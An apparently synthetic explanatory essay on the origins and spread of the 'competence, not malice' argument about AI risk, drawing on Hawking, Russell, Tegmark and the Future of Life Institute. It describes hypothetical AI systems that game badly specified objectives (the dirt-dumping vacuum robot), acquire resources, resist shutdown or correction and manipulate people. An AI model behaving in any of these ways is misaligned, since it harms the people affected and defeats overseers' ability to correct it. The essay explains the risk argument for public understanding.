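# "Competence, Not Malice": How Stephen Hawking and the Future of Life Institute Spread an Argument About AI Risk

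## What was the argument before it became a slogan?

"Competence, not malice" is shorthand for the argument that a highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm without wishing anyone ill, because it is good at pursuing a goal that differs from what people want. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the idea its best-known wording in October 2015, when he told Reddit users that the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, had publicly laid out the reasoning eleven months earlier, drawing on work by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, did much to popularize the argument.

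### Three claims in one phrase

In the slogan, "malice" (some versions use "malevolence") means wanting to harm someone for the sake of harming them. "Competence" means skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are. The slogan contains three claims, and a person could accept one and reject another.

One claim is that harm does not require ill will. People who build a hydroelectric dam rarely hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the valley, the ants drown. Tegmark (2015) used this example in *Let's Get Prepared!* to answer people who object that AI is not intrinsically malevolent. He agreed with them, but thought AI could still cause harm because a machine's goals may clash with ours.

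Another part of the argument is that the risk does not depend on whether AI is conscious, meaning whether it has subjective experience. Reviewing Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (the title refers to AI that is much better than humans at nearly every mental task), the philosopher John Searle objected that a malicious machine would need real malice, which requires consciousness, and that computers have none. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that Bostrom's worry never involved malice. A program that ranks possible plans and carries out the top one may end up treating people as resources or competition, whether or not it feels anything. This would hold even if Searle were entirely right about machine minds, just as a chess program can win without having,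 on his view, any desire to win.

The remaining claim is that greater skill makes a wrong goal more harmful. In an essay for the website Edge, Russell wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". His example was Bostrom's machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. A weak machine with that goal would do little harm, but a sufficiently inventive one would try to turn all the matter within reach into paper clips. Russell admitted that researchers did not yet understand how much the danger from small errors in the goal grows as decision-making improves.

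The argument requires misaligned goals as well as competence, but the slogan leaves that premise out. Misaligned goals are goals that differ from what the people affected want. Competence is not dangerous by itself, and most AI researchers would like to build a very skilled machine whose goals match those of the people it affects.

### From an op-ed to a mechanism

In the spring of 2014, well over a year before the Reddit answer, Hawking, Russell and Tegmark wrote an op-ed with the Nobel laureate physicist Frank Wilczek. The Independent ran it under a headline that named Hawking but not the other three. The occasion was *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film about a superhuman machine. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In the short term, they argued, the effects depend on who controls AI, but "the long-term impact depends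 on whether it can be controlled at all". They also imagined aliens telling humanity that they would arrive in a few decades, and humanity replying that it would leave the lights on.

The op-ed lists things that a superhuman machine might do, such as outsmarting financial markets or developing weapons nobody understands, but it doesn't explain why the machine would do them in ways that harm people.

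In Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, the technologist Jaron Lanier argued that fear of thinking machines distracts from the real trouble. He pictured cheap drones that kill people at random. He thought it hardly mattered whether terrorists or an algorithm sent them, because the danger lies in the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. Russell (2014) responded to the discussion on 14 November in *Of myths and moonshine*, explaining that the primary concern is not "spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make ...". MIRI reprinted the core of his comment within two months.

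"High-quality" has a technical sense here. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. A decision-maker of the kind Russell had in mind works out, for each action *a*, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome *o* is:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility, EU. Human designers usually supply the utility function, U, and the formula includes no check on whether U is a sensible thing to want.

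In an example with invented numbers, plan A has a 90 percent chance of a result worth 10 and a 10 percent chance of an accident worth −50, so its expected utility is 9 − 5 = 4. Plan B is safe and worth 5. A machine with the full utility function picks B. If the designers forgot to include the accident, the machine counts it as 0, scores plan A at 9 and picks A, without making an arithmetic error or aiming to cause an accident.

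That is the first of the two problems Russell named. The utility function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. The second concerns instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help with almost any other goal. A sufficiently capable system, he wrote, will prefer to stay in existence and to gather materials and computing power, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". For example, a machine built to make paper clips can't make them if someone switches it off. A machine with a faulty goal therefore has a reason to resist correction and to compete with people for the resources they use.

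Russell added a point from optimisation theory. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values because the objective doesn't limit them. One of those others may be something people care about. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) gives the example of someone who must reduce traffic congestion in San Francisco at all costs. Closing every bridge from 5 to 10 in the morning would achieve this, but it would also keep people from getting to work, which the objective leaves out. Russell compared such results to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

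None of this contains the later slogan, and there is no known instance of Russell contrasting "malice" with "competence" in those words before October 2015. He made the same contrast in nearly the same words in January 2015, in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, a set of slides for a talk. There he listed "Spontaneous malevolence" among common misconceptions and answered, "One need assume only competent decision making". On the next slide he added the premise missing from that line, describing the danger as AI that is incredibly good at achieving something other than what people really want. He covered misuse, harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system, on a separate slide. On another, he answered Lanier's point about actuators by saying that an internet connection is more than enough to affect humanity; "after all, humans do it with words". In Quanta Magazine's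 *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, published in April 2015, Russell again explained the risk as a system very good at optimising a utility function that "isn't quite right", and did not mention malice.

### The open letter of January 2015

Russell gave the talk at a conference that FLI held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge supported the event, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The organisers did not admit journalists or let anyone share a speaker's remarks without permission. Bostrom, Elon Musk and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind attended, as did economists and lawyers. A participant from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015) recorded that an open letter circulated among the guests.

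The letter is short and mild. It says that AI research is progressing steadily, that the benefits could be huge (including the end of disease and poverty), and that the field has so far concentrated on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". It recommends more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". This demand follows from Russell's argument. If the danger is a capable system with the wrong goal, the remedy is to work on getting the goal right. The letter asks for that work without describing the danger, and its strongest warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls".

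Two accounts of who wrote the letter differ somewhat but are broadly compatible. Quanta Magazine reported that Russell drafted it and signed first. FLI's FAQ described it as an initiative of the institute, especially of its founders and Russell, in collaboration with AI researchers. *AI Magazine* later reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, with ten authors (Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues, 2015). These are the first ten names on FLI's list of prominent signatories, in the same order, so the byline is poor evidence of who wrote the letter.

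The letter was impressive mainly for who signed it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading figures in neural networks, along with Bostrom, Musk, Hawking, Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. They endorsed research into making AI systems do what people want, which a person can support without expecting a catastrophe if it fails.

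The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), came out on Sunday 11 January, before Hawking's Reddit answer, although FLI's own copy is dated 28 October 2015. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reproduced the text that day, when more than 70 scientists had already signed, and FLI posted its own announcement, Galef (2015), *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The October date probably comes from a reorganisation of the website, since FLI's page about the January conference also has an October date. The letter's page gives two signature counts, "over 8,000" in a sentence of the text and 11,251 on the counter, probably because people kept signing after that sentence was written.

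### Four ways to fail

A longer technical document accompanied the letter, published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). Daniel Dewey was then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. Much of the document concerns unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, privacy and autonomous weapons. The part relevant to the slogan sorts the ways an AI system can fail to perform as desired into four areas of research.

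Verification, which addresses the question "Did I build the system right?", aims to prove that a system has certain formal properties. Engineers had already done this for some ordinary software, including seL4, an operating-system kernel mathematically guaranteed against crashes and unsafe operations. AI systems are harder to verify because a robot works in an environment its designers only partly know, and a learning system changes after its designers have finished building it.

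Validity is the question "Did I build the right system?" A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even with a correct proof, the result can be bad, because the real world may violate φ or ψ may be the wrong requirement. The second case is a specification error, a fault in the stated goal. A system can meet that goal exactly and still do something unwanted. Russell and colleagues remark that writing a correct specification is often harder than writing correct code. Nobody can prove a specification correct, either, because there is no formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

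Their example, from Russell and Norvig's textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. Because the robot can also empty its dirt container, it collects the dirt, dumps it on the floor and collects it again.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is the robot's best plan. Suppose the floor holds 50 grams of dust, the robot picks up 10 grams a minute and earns one point per gram, and dumping the full container takes a minute. A robot that only cleans will finish in five minutes with 50 points and earn nothing for the rest of the hour. A robot that collects all the dust and then dumps it back on the floor will complete a round every six minutes, or ten rounds an hour, and earn 500 points.

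The cleaning robot could be less intelligent than its owner. If it never discovers that dumping dirt raises its score, the bad instruction does no damage and the owner gets a clean floor. The fault appears only once the robot is clever enough to exploit it, and a faster robot would exploit it more often.

The authors' remedy is to make the requirement about the cleanliness of the floor. With the same numbers, let the robot lose a point for each gram still on the floor at the end of each minute. Simple cleaning now costs 40 + 30 + 20 + 10 + 0 = 100 points in the first five minutes and nothing afterwards. Each round of collecting and dumping costs 150, or 1,500 over the hour. The robot is exactly as competent as before and now leaves the dust in the container. (Actual machines of this sort may not have goals at all. The Future of Life Institute has pointed out that a Roomba just executes a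 procedure its designers expect to work most of the time.)

Security is the only area not summed up in a short question. The paper describes the task as "how to prevent intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties". The malice that matters here is human, from hackers and other hostile people. Security doesn't cover an oppressive government that uses its own weapons as designed, because that government is not an unauthorised party. The paper deals with that worry in its pages on law and ethics, which raise the question of whether autonomous weapons might become the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists.

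Research on control addresses the question, "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" For cars and weapons, this mostly means working out when a human should take over. In the long term, instrumental goals make control harder, because a system choosing the actions that best complete its task has reason to avoid being shut down or altered. Researchers call systems that don't behave this way "corrigible", and "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" says the problem of designing them appears tractable.

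The worry behind "competence" thus falls mainly under validity, and its consequences fall under control. The slogan appears in neither the letter nor the paper.

### The headlines

Newspapers and websites were less restrained. BBC News' headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was nearly the opposite of the truth, since the signatories had asked for more research. The story itself was fairer, though it repeated Hawking's warning from the previous month that AI could "spell the end of the human race". On the technology site CNET, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) opened by saying that a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" was still decades away. "Sociopathic" describes a person with a disordered character, so the first sentence brought back the malice that Russell had taken such trouble to remove.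 The news agency AFP was more restrained, with the headline *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015).

Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticized the BBC and CNET stories by name for not quoting anyone who had worked on the letter. The magazine interviewed Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to it. He said that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us", and that he was concerned about systems with fairly high-level goals reaching them in ways nobody anticipated. This is the same problem as in the vacuum cleaner example. His comments suggest that the argument about wrong goals had support among researchers who did not accept the more dramatic forecasts.

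*Popular Science* was right about the letter's tone but overstated its case about the substance. The accompanying paper does discuss superintelligence and machines that resist shutdown, and within days the magazine added a note saying that it had underplayed FLI's interest in the subject. Musk had just given the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and had spoken of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover.

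Tegmark complained that the media took only a day to describe the letter as "apocalyptic". FLI's FAQ addressed the fear of malevolent robots, saying that a superintelligent system whose goals were neutral or even benevolent, but badly specified, was much more likely than anything in the *Terminator* films.

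## What did Hawking say on Reddit, and were the words his own?

The moderators of Reddit's science forum held Hawking's "Ask Me Anything" (AMA), an event in which a guest answers users' questions, in two stages rather than live. They did so because amyotrophic lateral sclerosis had left him almost completely paralysed and he wrote by picking words from a computer screen, as Fortune (2015) reported when questions opened on 27 July. Users posted questions and voted on them, and Hawking chose the ones he felt able to answer. The moderators posted his replies on 8 October, more than ten weeks later. In *Science AMA Series* (Hawking and r/Science AMAs, 2023), an archived copy of their post, they explained that the level of interest had overwhelmed him.

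The AMA was part of a campaign by WIRED magazine and the telecoms company Nokia about the future of technology. WIRED's press release, *Stephen Hawking Answers Questions About The Future Of Technology, Artificial Intelligence* (PR Newswire, 2015), reported over nine thousand comments and ranked the AMA as the third-largest in Reddit's history. According to UPI, Hawking answered nine questions, writing at about 15 words a minute in his free time over several weeks. Six of the nine were about AI or automation.

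### The teacher's question

The slogan came in a reply to a teacher of AI and robotics, whose classes always ended up having what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation". *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the whole exchange. The teacher thought the media had exaggerated the danger and that the real problem was "edge case unpredictability", meaning that complex code can misbehave in rare situations its programmers did not foresee. The teacher wrote that software has no motives or "evil morality" and that all it does, however ruthlessly, is "optimize a function that we ourselves wrote and designed". The teacher asked whether it was naive to tell students to discount "evil AI", and whether Hawking's view could be reconciled with this one.

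Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent what people say. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", he wrote. A superintelligent AI would be very good at achieving its goals, and "if those goals aren't aligned with ours, we're in trouble". He compared the AI to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without being an "evil ant-hater". He ended by asking the teacher to encourage students to think about not only how to create AI but also how to make sure its use is beneficial.

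The teacher had rejected malice as the danger before Hawking did. The teacher worried about code that goes wrong in unusual cases, while Hawking worried about a machine that works very well. But Hawking didn't take up the most useful part of the question, the remark that "we ourselves" write the function. People can write it badly, which was Russell's point in 2014. Hawking's condition about aligned goals allows for that mistake but doesn't describe it.

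WIRED shortened the question for its press release, leaving only the complaint that the media present Hawking as a believer in "Terminator-style" evil AI. It also cut the mention of the function and Hawking's closing request about the students. The Independent used the short version, so the slogan looked to its readers like a response to a film, although Hawking was answering someone who already understood half the argument.

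### The other answers

In several other replies, Hawking gave steps in the argument that the slogan leaves out. One user doubted that a creature could become more intelligent than its creator. Hawking answered that humans are smarter than their ape-like ancestors, and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. He thought the threshold to watch is when an AI becomes better than people at designing AI. It could then improve itself repeatedly without human help, and the result might be an "intelligence explosion" that ends with machines further above us in intelligence than we are above snails. The anthill example needs a gap of roughly that size, because a builder only slightly more capable than the ants might be unable to build the dam.

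A biologist raised a better objection, that species compete for resources because billions of years of selection have favoured the ones that reproduce most, and nothing comparable has shaped AI. Hawking agreed that people should not expect a machine to have the goals of an evolved creature, since its designers could in principle give it any goals at all. But he cited Omohundro's argument that an extremely intelligent AI will "probably develop a drive to survive and acquire more resources" as a means to its other goals, which could cause trouble for the people whose resources it took. He gave the same reply, almost word for word, to another user who had asked whether an AI would have a will to survive.

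A recent graduate asked whether Hawking's warnings concerned current techniques or the distant future, and Hawking said the distant future. He wrote that AI researchers had no consensus about when human-level AI would arrive, so nobody should trust anyone who claims to know whether it will happen in their lifetime. He wanted the field to aim for "beneficial intelligence" and to begin the research immediately, since it might take decades.

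His answer about unemployment concerned a different danger. If machines produce everything, he wrote, everyone could live in luxury if the wealth is shared, or most people could end up poor if the machines' owners successfully lobby against sharing it. In the second case, the machines may do exactly what their owners want. The harm comes from the owners' choices, and better-aligned machines would not prevent it.

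### What the ants can show

The anthill example is good evidence that a stronger party can destroy a weaker one without hating it, because the stronger party gives little or no weight to the weaker one's survival.

How little a builder must value the anthill before flooding it depends on how much benefit would be lost by sparing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dam in the ants' valley would produce 100 units of benefit and a dam in the next valley, which has no ants, would produce 99. A builder who gives the anthill no value floods it for one extra unit. A builder who values it at 2 chooses the other valley. The example shows that a very capable AI can destroy humanity if its plans conflict with human survival and it values people less than what it would give up to spare them. It doesn't prove that such an AI would do so. Omohundro's argument about resources gives a reason to expect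 the conflict, but the story doesn't explain why the AI would value people so little.

That requires something like a specification error, which the anthill story doesn't contain. The builder wants electricity and gets it, and nobody has given the builder a badly worded order. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* gives an example that does fit, in which a passenger tells an obedient intelligent car to reach the airport as fast as possible and arrives covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. The person who gave the instruction is the one who suffers. The anthill story would be similar if the ants had designed the builder and asked for plenty of water near the nest, and the builder had then put a reservoir on top of it.

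Unlike ants, which did not build us, people have a chance to choose an AI's goals, test it first or decide against building it. While a machine is still being designed, the analogy therefore makes humanity's position look more hopeless than it is. It fits better once a far more capable machine exists, has the wrong goals and resists correction. That difference supports Hawking's advice to start early.

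Tegmark explained the two ideas separately when the columnist David Pogue interviewed him for Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. He used the anthill to explain conflicting goals and the story of King Midas to explain why people can't simply program an AI not to hurt them. Hawking's Reddit answer uses the ant example but doesn't mention Midas.

### Who wrote it first?

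The interview is also evidence of where Hawking's words came from. Tegmark had used a simpler version of the anthill example on the website Edge in early 2015, and the passage on FLI's "Benefits & Risks" page is almost the same as Hawking's. The table compares the four versions.

| Part of the passage | Tegmark on Edge, early 2015 | Tegmark in Scientific American, October 2015 | Hawking on Reddit, 8 October 2015 | Future of Life Institute, undated |
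|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan | Agrees that AI "isn't intrinsically malevolent" | None | "isn't malice but competence" | "isn't malevolence but competence" |
| Goals | "may one day clash with yours" | "weren't aligned with the goals of the ants" | "if those goals aren't aligned with ours, we're in trouble" | "if those goals aren't aligned with ours, we have a problem" |
| No hatred | "Humans don't generally hate ants" | "It's not that you're an evil ant-killer" | "You're probably not an evil ant-hater" | Same as Hawking |
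| Project | "a hydroelectric dam" | "this big hydroelectric plant", for "green energy" | "a hydroelectric green energy project" | Same as Hawking |
| Outcome | "too bad for the ants" | "too bad for the ants" | "too bad for the ants" | "too bad for the ants" |
| Lesson | None | "so that we don't end up being those ants" | "Let's not place humanity in the position of those ants" | "never place humanity in the position of those ants" |

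All 39 words of Hawking's sentence about the ant-hater and the flooded anthill appear in the same order on FLI's page. Two people would not write that independently, so either one text was the source of the other or both came from a shared draft.

The anthill example was published under Tegmark's name well before the AMA. His Edge answer mentions press coverage of the January open letter, and Edge's *Intelligent Machines* (2015), dated 3 February, about eight months before Hawking's reply, discusses the question he was answering. The same Edge answer includes a version of another line from the AMA, that advanced AI could be the "best or worst thing ever" to happen to humankind. The *Scientific American* interview is even closer to Hawking's wording, but its date is weak evidence of which came first. Pogue must have spoken to Tegmark before the October issue went to press, and Hawking may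 also have finished his answer by then.

The slogan is harder to trace. The idea was already in circulation: Russell had drawn nearly the same contrast in his January slides, and the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had described human extinction as a possible side effect of AI rather than something a machine would want. But Hawking's answer is the earliest securely dated text with "malice" and "competence" in this form. FLI's page probably came later. On 18 November 2015, Conn (2015) wrote in *FLI November Newsletter* that the institute was still developing a website section with background on the major risks, and a reprint by the news agency Pressenza gives the page's original address as part of a section named "background". Still, FLI could have written the text long before it built the section.

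The October dates on FLI's relaunched website are little help here either. Its AI FAQ is dated 12 October, but Future of Life Institute (2015) had already announced the FAQ in a summer newsletter. Tegmark's post of the AMA answers has the same date, which is plausible in that case because he wrote that the answers had "just" come out.

In that post Tegmark called Hawking "our Scientific Advisory Board member", so the two men had an obvious way to share text, and they had already written the 2014 op-ed together. Tegmark did not mention helping with the answers, and neither did the moderators or WIRED. Some years later he told Big Think that people should worry about "not malice but competence", then gave the example of the dam and the ants in the first person, without crediting Hawking or claiming to have written the line. Tegmark published the anthill example first, but the available evidence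 doesn't show who coined the slogan or who drafted Hawking's reply.

### Headlines and a posthumous book

Press reports quoted Hawking accurately more often than they explained his idea accurately. The Independent ran a headline warning that AI could wipe out humanity and that "humans will be like ants". Its story explained that computers might become so competent that they "kill us by accident". That is close, but the builder in Hawking's example doesn't flood the anthill by accident. The builder may know it is there and go ahead because the electricity matters more. CNN Money's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015) was more accurate and introduced the passage with Hawking's complaint about misrepresentation.

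The oddest version came from the technology site eTeknix. Allen's *Professor Stephen Hawking is Scared of AI "Incompetence"* reversed the slogan in its headline, then quoted it correctly in the first paragraph. Allen tried to reconcile the two by suggesting that humanity needed a middle ground between "under- and over-competence". Hawking's answer includes no such middle ground, since it says the trouble depends on the AI's goals. Allen also attributed to Hawking a question about unemployment that a Reddit user had asked.

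Other outlets led with different parts of the AMA. Quartz led with jobs and inequality. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking says 'women are the most intriguing mystery' in Reddit AMA* took its headline from a joke, and noted that AI was not Hawking's area of expertise but that he had "a knack for getting people to listen". People who already worried about AI were delighted. One online commenter, who had donated to MIRI under its earlier name, said the subject was now officially mainstream, but wished for a much shorter version of a well-known essay about genies and badly worded wishes. A story like that would have illustrated a badly specified goal, which Hawking's ant analogy does not.

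When Hawking died in March 2018, VentureBeat quoted the anthill passage to show that his view of AI was subtler than his reputation suggested. That October, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (Hawking, 2018) repeated the slogan, the condition about goals and the ants almost word for word. The chapter also reuses the 2014 op-ed's joke about aliens and some of the open letter's language. According to the publisher's note, the book drew on Hawking's archive of speeches, interviews and essays, and his colleagues, family and estate helped complete it after his death. The passage's appearance in the book is therefore not evidence that he wrote it himself.

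A little earlier in the same chapter, Hawking wrote that AI could in future "develop a will of its own", and that this will could conflict with ours. That fits badly with the slogan. The Washington Times (2018) put this line and the slogan in a single quotation, with an ellipsis between them. The two are compatible if "will" just means a set of goals, but a machine that develops a will of its own sounds much more like the *Terminator* films than like an engineer building a dam.

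## How did the Future of Life Institute and popular explainers pass the line on?

In August 2016, ten months after Hawking's Reddit answers, Tegmark wrote *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a Future of Life Institute web page about the mistakes people make when they argue about AI. The institute's *FLI August, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) announced it as a new feature he had created as part of his talk at Effective Altruism Global, a conference in Berkeley for people who want to do as much good as they can. The page explains the slogan at greater length than Hawking's answer did.

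### The myths page

Tegmark wanted to clear away what he called "boring pseudo-controversies", in which people misunderstand each other, and leave time for questions on which experts really disagree. His examples included whether to develop autonomous weapons and what people want to happen to jobs. He sorted the myths into three groups.

The timeline myths are claims to know when superhuman AI will arrive. Tegmark answered people who are sure it will come this century by citing the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth, which suggested that ten men could make a significant advance in two months. For those sure it won't, he cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

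In discussing the controversy myths, Tegmark denied that only technophobes worry about AI and that safety research is very controversial. He argued that a modest investment in safety research makes sense if the risk is merely "non-negligible", just as people insure their homes without believing that a fire is likely. This is a good argument for a modest investment, but it would not justify a much more expensive precaution, such as giving up the technology.

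The last group covers the risks themselves and opens with the newspaper headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind." Tegmark joked that articles like this are impressive because they neatly sum up the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about. They combine up to three misconceptions, about consciousness, evil and robots, which he addressed one at a time.

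He wrote that consciousness is irrelevant to the risk. If a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car is conscious.

Tegmark called the fear of machines turning evil "another red herring". "The real worry isn't malevolence, but competence", he explained, because a superintelligent AI is by definition very good at attaining its goals, whatever they are. People therefore need to make sure that its goals are aligned with theirs, he argued. Tegmark kept Hawking's condition about goals but restated it as a task.

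The words "by definition" matter because they make competence part of what superintelligence means. The following year, in *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) defined intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals", whether those goals are good or bad. On that definition, nobody needs evidence that a superintelligent machine would be competent. The open question is which goals it would have.

Tegmark wrote that a misaligned superhuman intelligence would need only an internet connection, not a robot body. It could make money and then pay or manipulate people to do its work without their realising it.

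Tegmark used two more examples to answer related myths. The first myth is that machines can't have goals, and he replied that this wouldn't comfort anyone being chased by a heat-seeking missile. The missile behaves as if it has the goal of hitting its target, and the argument requires only that sense of "goal". The missile is a less useful example of misaligned goals, because when it hits its target it does what the person who fired it wanted. The second myth is that machines can't control humans. Tegmark replied that people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger. He said only that "it's possible that we might also cede control" if we stop being the smartest beings on the planet.

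### A case of malice in the other explainer

FLI's "Benefits & Risks" page makes some of the same points, and the institute later added the full text of the myths page to it. The combined page contains the slogan twice, each time with a different version of the ant story.

The Future of Life Institute describes two ways AI could be dangerous. People could program an AI to do something devastating, as with autonomous weapons, which could cause mass casualties "in the hands of the wrong person". Or people could give an AI a beneficial task and it could find a destructive way to carry it out. For instance, an AI in charge of a large geoengineering project might wreck ecosystems as a side effect and treat human attempts to stop it as a threat.

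The page then says its examples illustrate that "the concern about advanced AI isn't malevolence but competence". The geoengineering project does illustrate this, but the weapon doesn't, because much of its danger comes from the malevolence of the person using it. FLI presumably meant malevolence in the machine, but the sentence doesn't specify that, and readers could conclude that malice of any kind is a side issue.

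### From the web page to the book

Much of the first chapter of *Life 3.0* repeats the myths page almost word for word. Tegmark often wrote "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) where the page has "AI", and he defined AGI as the ability to accomplish any goal at least as well as humans. He also replaced the page's plain ant story with the one from Hawking's answer, which includes the ant-hater and the green energy project.

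The web page and the book also give different results for a poll that asked researchers at FLI's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico to guess when human-level AI would arrive. The median answer is 2045 on the web page and 2055 in the book. One of these dates is presumably a mistake.

A figure in the book lists the myths in a table with a correction beside each. It replaces the worry that AI will turn evil or conscious with the worry that AI will become competent while having goals misaligned with ours. This wording is better than the slogan because it keeps the premise about goals and is nearly as short.

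Hawking's sentence appears in the seventh chapter of Tegmark's book, where Tegmark writes that the real risk "with AGI isn't malice but competence". The condition about goals follows, but the passage does not mention Hawking. When the book came out, Kumar (2017) printed the sentence as an excerpt in *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter*. Readers who met the line there had good reason to think it was Tegmark's, and they may have been right, given the doubts about who drafted Hawking's answer.

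In the chapter, Tegmark also explains why the condition is hard to meet. He divides the problem into getting an AI to learn people's goals, adopt them and retain them.

Learning what people value is difficult because their behaviour is ambiguous. An AI that sees a firefighter run into a burning building and carry out a baby could conclude that she values the baby's life more than her own comfort, or that she was cold and wanted to warm up. One example can't show which explanation is right, so researchers hope that a machine could work out what people value by watching many of their decisions.

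An AI that has learned people's goals may still not adopt them, just as you can know what a politician wants without wanting it yourself. Tegmark thought people might have only a short time to fix this. Early on, the machine is too limited to understand human goals. Later it may understand them perfectly and be powerful enough to stop anyone from changing its own. A child takes years to get from the first stage to the second, but a machine that rapidly improves itself might take days or hours.

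Finally, an AI that has adopted the right goals might lose them as it becomes more intelligent. Tegmark told Big Think that his children were much more excited about Lego when they were little, and that he didn't want machines to outgrow looking after humanity in the same way.

Tegmark also qualified the slogan in the chapter. A mousetrap snaps shut on bare toes because it cannot tell them from a mouse, and many fatal industrial accidents happen because machines cannot recognize a person. He pointed out that smarter machines would solve many problems of this kind, so more competence would make such machines safer. Competence becomes a danger when a machine has the wrong goals and is capable enough to defeat people's attempts to correct it.

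### Copies

Some outlets reprinted the text. Futurism, a technology news site, ran most of "Benefits & Risks" nearly word for word, including the phrase "At FLI we recognize". The body of the article kept the slogan, the condition and the ants, but a pull quote cut one sentence short. FLI's text says strong AI might be the last event in human history "unless we learn to align the goals of the AI with ours", while the pull quote stops at "it might also be the last". The news agency Pressenza also republished the FLI page, with a link to the original.

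The World Economic Forum had worked directly from Hawking's Reddit answers in October 2015. Its summary kept his slogan, the condition he attached to it, the ant analogy and his closing advice about students, which WIRED had cut. However, it shortened the teacher's long question to "Is Artificial Intelligence evil?", which would make readers think Hawking was correcting a beginner.

### Tegmark's other versions

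Tegmark also took the argument to people who were unlikely to read an institute's web page. In 2017 he worked with MinutePhysics, a YouTube channel that makes short animated science films, on a video that Kumar described as based on the discussion in *Life 3.0*. It had about 900,000 views by March 2019, according to Net Literacy's *Myths and Facts About Superintelligent AI* (2019), an entry in a collection of AI resources. The entry introduces the video with a choice between supercomputers that might destroy humanity and a tool that people can control as they control computers now. It doesn't mention goals, so a teacher who read only the description would miss the argument's main point.

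He also gave a TED talk, which the institute announced in *FLI June, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018). According to the transcript in Amara's *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, he said that the real threat from AGI "isn't malice, like in silly Hollywood movies, but competence". He explained competence in the same sentence as AGI accomplishing goals "that just aren't aligned with ours", so anyone who quotes the whole sentence includes the condition that the goals are misaligned.

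In the talk, Tegmark used the West African black rhino instead of ants, saying that people drove it to extinction without being "evil rhinoceros haters". The rhino has the advantage of being a real case, but it illustrates a different kind of harm. Poachers killed rhinos deliberately for their horns, whereas the dam builder has no use for the ants, which die as a side effect. The rhino therefore better fits the fear that an AI might treat people as a resource, and the anthill better fits the fear that it might barely take them into account.

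For Big Think, Tegmark added the contrasting example of babies, who live among people far more intelligent than they are. This usually works out well because their parents' goals are "wonderfully aligned" with theirs. Since the gap in competence is enormous and the result is usually good, competence can't be the whole problem.

### Independent versions

Similar wording doesn't prove that a writer borrowed from Hawking or FLI. On 30 August 2016, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Rise of Robots* drew attention to a Guardian article by Olivia Solon whose headline was an instruction to "Forget Evil AI" because the real risk was "Far More Insidious". The centre was Russell's new research group at Berkeley, and he had been making this argument since before the Reddit event, so an article about his views need not have drawn on Hawking. The headline keeps the denial that AI is evil but leaves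 out competence and goals. "Insidious" is also an odd word for a machine that does precisely what someone asked, because it suggests treachery.

In the 2018 documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, Elon Musk gave a version of the ant analogy in which people build a road and an anthill happens to be in the way. He said that AI needn't be evil to destroy humanity if it has a goal and humanity is in the way. He didn't use the word "aligned", but he stated the same condition as FLI in plainer language. Given his ties to FLI, Musk may have taken the analogy from it, though there is no direct evidence that he did.

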